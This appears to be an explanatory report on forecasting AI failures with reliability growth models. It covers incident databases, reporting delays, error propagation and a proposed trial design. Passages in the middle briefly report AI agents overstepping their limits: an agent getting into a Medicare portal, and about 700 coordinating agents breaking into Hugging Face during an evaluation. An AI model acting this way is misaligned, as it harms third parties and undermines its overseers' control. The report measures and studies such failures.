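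OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It had also tested how often successive models gave undesired responses in difficult conversations of this kind. From these tests, Mengesha and colleagues estimated a failure rate of 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They combined the rates with estimates of how many people used chatbots:

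| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with an undesired response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with an undesired response | 60% | 33% |

The number of failures rose by two thirds while the failure rate fell by nearly half. A growth model fitted to the failure counts alone would have shown the chatbots getting worse. The annual rate also averages over different model versions. By the end of 2025, the latest model's estimated failure rate was a quarter of the year's average, so a forecast for January based on that average would have been far too high.

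These estimates are rough. OpenAI's percentages came from deliberately challenging conversations, so they may greatly overstate the failure rate in ordinary use. Mengesha and colleagues also had to apply them to other companies' chatbots and to earlier models that OpenAI did not include. When they allowed for uncertainty, their calculation gave a weight of only 59% to the conclusion that use was rising while harm per conversation was falling. OpenAI could make a much better estimate by checking a random sample of real conversations with each version.

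### Public collections of incidents

The AI Incident Database is a public collection that anyone can add to, subject to review by editors. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as a case in which an AI system is implicated in an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. The database records public allegations, and editors do not rule on whether each one is true.

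An incident in this sense differs from a failure. The editors would not usually record a chatbot's wrong answer if nobody relied on it, but they do record deliberate misuse, such as fraud using a cloned voice, even if the software did what its user wanted.

The collection has grown quickly. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) counts over 750 incidents, documented by more than 3,000 reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports by 13 October 2025. The number of reports had reached 6,173 by May 2026, when McGregor presented the database at a workshop of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (*The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, 2026).

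A report here is a source document, such as a news story or a court filing, and each incident has more than four on average. An analyst who counted reports as failures would count a second newspaper's story about the same incident as another failure. Counting incidents avoids this, but the date an incident enters the database partly reflects how busy the editors are. The incident date can also be unreliable, because editors use the date of the event only if they know it. Otherwise they use the date of the first harm, then that of a legal filing or first report, and the publication date as a last resort.

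The criteria for what counts as an incident also change. The AI Incident Database describes its criteria as a growing set of rules, and its editors proposed new definitions after working through more than 2,000 reports. The guide's latest version, dated 1 October 2026, allows a whole campaign to be recorded as one incident and events within it as separate incidents, so an analyst who counted every incident would count some events twice.

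The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a more automated collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The monitor detects incidents from groups of news articles about the same event, using a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The grouping is imperfect. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 matching entries for 2025 in their study of chatbots and self-harm, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general accounts of the problem.

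Neither collection is meant to measure how often AI systems fail. The OECD's *AI Incidents* page says that the incidents reported in the media and academic publications are probably a small subset of the total. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* therefore compares the shares of coverage given to 14 themes. These shares show what journalists are writing about, but a theme's share can rise simply because coverage of other themes has fallen.

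Readers may still take such counts as evidence about risk. Abraham and colleagues describe a 2026 blog post on the AI Incident Database that called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline attributed a similar claim to a "study".

### Models fitted to incident reports

None of the studies described here fits a software reliability growth model to a general collection of AI incidents. Abraham and colleagues came closest when they tried to decide whether a type of incident is rare, spreading, established or under control. They tried to correct the counts for reporting delays, amount of use and media attention before looking for changes in the rate.

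For autonomous vehicles, they had 75 incidents over 128 months, and 57% of the months had none. They divided the counts by the miles that companies drove in California, although the incident database is not limited to California. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, in which each month belongs to one of several unobserved states, and estimated the most likely state for each month. They chose six states to match their six phases of risk and acknowledged that the counts were too sparse to choose the number formally.

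A growth model would also have had little data. Even if predictions could be tested against all 75 incidents, a u-plot would probably not reveal a constant 25% overstatement of the mean time between incidents.

Abraham and colleagues had no direct measure of deepfake use, so they counted the stars that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had given to eight popular deepfake tools, and halved the weight of each star every two years. Giving a star takes little effort and does not show that anyone used the tool, so a change in the adjusted rate could come from the star count.

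Abraham and colleagues conclude that this kind of modelling is inadequate for determining risk by itself, and recommend that a panel of experts use it alongside other evidence. McGregor, a co-author, told the workshop that nowcasting (estimating how many events have already happened, including those not yet reported) was possible but "super hard".

### An event that took three months to appear

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but this became public only in September. A forecaster using public reports in July would therefore have undercounted June's failures.

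Such delays may be common. In Abraham and colleagues' vehicle data, reports appeared an average of 170 days after the incident. If delays followed an exponential distribution with that mean, about 24% of incidents from mid-June would be public by the end of July, and 47% by the end of September.

An analyst could correct for this. If six June incidents were public by the end of July, dividing by 0.24 would give an estimate of 25. But because six is a small count, the 95% limits would be about 9 and 55, even if the delays were known exactly. The delays would also be uncertain, because companies' decisions about disclosure can change and some incidents never become public.

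Late reports also make forecasts harder to check. A forecast of five incidents for June might look too high in July and too low in September. The analyst has to decide in advance when to treat a month's count as final, and wait until then to score the forecast.

### One failure or hundreds?

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber-security evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. METR also found that the agents had exchanged messages, so their actions were not 700 independent failures.

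Suppose a company records this event and 20 unrelated failures in one year. If it counts each agent as a separate failure, it has 720 failures, and a Poisson model with that rate predicts between about 667 and 773 for the following year. But a year with no such event would have about 20 failures, and a year with two would have about 1,420, both far outside the predicted range.

The intrusion should count as one event in a forecast of how often such attacks begin. The number of agents involved measures the intrusion's size, which needs a separate forecast. A single large event provides almost no basis for forecasting the size of the next one.

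Other models allow one failure to cause more. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, modelled how errors spread through the perception system of an autonomous vehicle. If the software that detects objects makes an error, the software that locates them may then make one too. In their model, the failure rate of the later stage is

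λ(t) = λ₀ + Σ αβe^(−β(t − tⱼ)),

where λ₀ is the rate of errors that arise in that stage itself and the sum covers the earlier stage's errors, at times tⱼ. Each of those errors causes α further errors on average, most of them soon afterwards if β is large. With α at 0.3, ten detection errors would lead to about three location errors. If the earlier stage has several components, each has its own α and β.

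Pan and colleagues tested the model in a driving simulator, where they inserted errors at rates meant to represent snow, rain and fog. They fitted it to the first 180 seconds of each run and predicted the number of errors in the next 20 seconds. They compared its predictions with those of models including Musa and Okumoto's logarithmic model, a Gompertz curve and a constant-rate Poisson process. Over 30 runs in each of seven scenarios, the new model had the lowest average prediction error, but its advantage was clear only when the inserted errors came in bursts.

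The test was unfavourable to the older models. In the scenarios with bursts, Pan and colleagues inserted errors from 50 to 100 seconds and again from 150 to 200, so errors were inserted during only 80 of the first 180 seconds but throughout the last 20. A constant rate fitted to the first 180 seconds would be too low for the last 20. The comparison did not include a forecast based only on the 20 seconds before that, which might have done well. Nobody repaired the simulated software during a run, so there was also no reliability growth for the logarithmic model to predict. Pan and colleagues leave tests on real operating data for future work.

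Their approach could still be useful for agents that influence one another, if the operator's log records the order of events. Public collections of failure reports seldom have enough detail to estimate how often one agent's failure leads to another's.

### What retraining does to a fault

In classic reliability growth models, a fault is a defect that programmers can find and remove, but a trained AI model may have no such defect. Its behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical settings, and retraining can change many of them at once. The same request may also fail once and succeed the next time, because many AI models generate their outputs partly at random.

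Retraining can make one kind of failure rarer without eliminating it, and make another more common. Suppose that retraining aimed at medical questions lowers their failure rate from 10% to 2% but raises the rate on all other questions from 1% to 3%. If medical questions are a tenth of the total, the overall failure rate rises from 1.9% to 2.9%.

A count of remaining faults means little for an AI system. The Littlewood–Verrall model is a better starting point because it treats the failure rate after each repair as uncertain and allows it to rise. But it assumes a repair after every failure, whereas an operator may log thousands of failures before replacing an AI model. Giving each version of the AI model its own failure rate would make more sense.

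A version's failure rate is easy to estimate if the version stays the same and people use it in a similar way. If there are 100 independent failures in a million requests, the estimate is one failure in 10,000, with 95% limits roughly 20% either side. Predicting the next version's failure rate is much harder, because a service that has had five versions provides only four examples of how a change of version affects the rate, even if it has logged 50,000 failures. The operator may also change the model's instructions, tools or safety filters, so the log has to include the version of the whole system.

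### How the three kinds of record compare

| What a growth model needs | Service outages | One operator's log | Public collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stable definition of failure | Possible if the severity grades stay the same | Possible if the operator fixes the definition in advance | No, because the rules change and inclusion depends on harm and publicity |
| Known exposure | Calendar time, and perhaps the number of changes | Requests or completed tasks | Usually unknown |
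| An identifiable version | Difficult when many components change separately | Yes, if the log covers the whole system | Often missing |
| Similar use over time | Uncertain as services grow | The operator can compare types of request | Unknown |
| Separate events | Possible after staff group related outages | Possible after the operator groups linked failures | Reports overlap, and campaigns may appear alongside their parts |

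Of the records in the table, only an operator's log could meet all five requirements, and only if the operator designed it with them in mind. An outage record can support useful forecasts of outages. A public collection may help its editors predict how many reports they will receive, but that forecast would not show whether AI systems were becoming more reliable.

### The best case for modelling trends

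A growth model can predict well without a correct account of retraining. Musa and Okumoto's model gave well-calibrated predictions of Waymo's next disengagement, even though Waymo kept changing software that relied on machine learning. If an operator's failure rate has been falling in a regular way, a simple curve may predict failures over the next few weeks better than an elaborate theory of how the software learns.

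Some errors in the data also matter less for trends than for absolute rates. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a bias cancels when an analyst compares two periods, as long as it is the same in both.

AI services also have the advantage of heavy use. A service that handles ten million requests a day and fails on one in 100,000 has about 100 failures a day, while the entire record for Musa's System 1 contains 136. An operator who could detect these failures could learn within days whether a forecast was badly wrong, and recalibrate it before the next major update.

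This is a good argument for forecasting frequent, clearly defined failures of one service. It is much weaker for events like the Hugging Face intrusion, which are rare, vary greatly in size and may depend on a capability that earlier versions did not have.

### A credible trial

No trial described here has tested growth models on the failures of a deployed AI model with known exposure and separate versions. Such a trial could start with an ordinary task. For instance, a retailer might use an AI agent to decide whether customers should receive refunds, and count a failure whenever the agent broke the retailer's written policy. The trial could work as follows:

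1. Before it starts, the retailer and an outside evaluator agree on what counts as a failure and which failures belong to the same event. They keep these rules throughout.
2. The retailer logs every request, with its time, its type and the version of the model, instructions, tools and filters that handled it.
3. Staff check a random sample of requests without knowing which version handled them.
4. Forecasters give their programs to the evaluator before the results are available. After each failure, the programs predict how many more checked requests there will be before the next one.
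5. Before each new version goes into use, the programs also predict its failure rate, and the evaluator records these forecasts.
6. The evaluator publishes the u-plots, y-plots and prequential likelihoods for all the programs, including those that did badly.

The random sample matters because customers who wrongly receive refunds are unlikely to complain. It also prevents the retailer from checking more requests after bad publicity and mistaking the extra failures for a decline in reliability. Another AI model could help check a larger sample, but an update to that model might change what counts as a failure, so people would have to keep testing its decisions. Mengesha and colleagues compared their own AI assessor with human assessors on two questions, which they acknowledge were too few to establish that it was equally good.

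The programs should be compared with a simple baseline. Within a version, the baseline would use that version's average failure rate so far. For a new version, it would use the previous version's failure rate. A moving average would be a useful second baseline because it did well in Yim's study.

Suppose staff check 2,000 requests a week and the agent fails on one in 200, or about ten a week. If the baseline overstated the failure rate by 25%, a program with the correct rate would typically need about 170 failures, or 17 weeks, to reach a likelihood ratio of 100 to 1 over the baseline. If the baseline overstated it by 50%, about 50 failures would be enough.

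Testing forecasts for new versions would take far longer. Six releases would provide only six outcomes, and a u-plot distance would have to reach about 0.52 to be significant at the 5% level. With 30 releases, the threshold would fall to about 0.24. Few services would have that many comparable releases within a year, so the evaluator would probably need to combine results from several services. The evaluator should score these forecasts separately, because hundreds of easy predictions within versions could otherwise hide bad ones about the next update's effects.

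### Would reporting laws supply the data?

Existing laws would supply little of the data needed for such predictions. Mengesha and colleagues describe two kinds of incident report under the European Union's AI Act. Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to national authorities once the duties for those systems apply. Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks report theirs to the EU's AI Office. The reports lead to individual investigations, and the Act does not require anyone to combine or publish the reports.

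California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, is narrower. It applies to a handful of companies developing the most advanced models and covers catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 2027. Neither law requires the reports to be made public. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026.

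These reporting duties may help officials respond to serious events, but they are poorly suited to testing a growth model. Serious events are too rare to produce a useful u-plot for a single version of a system. A regulator would also need data on how much the system was used to turn the reports into failure rates.

The AI Act's rules on monitoring after release are more promising. They require providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform in use, and an accompanying code of practice has similar provisions for general-purpose models with systemic risks. Neither specifies how to analyse the data. A regulator could ask providers to report failures, requests and versions in a common format, much as California asks vehicle companies to report their mileage.

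Companies have a reason to resist collecting data on accidents and malfunctions, because someone could sue the company using the same records that engineers use to improve a product. McGregor identifies this conflict as an obstacle. He also observes that governments have their own interest in the data, because they use AI systems extensively. A government department could require the logs in its contracts and run a trial on its own services without waiting for a new reporting law.
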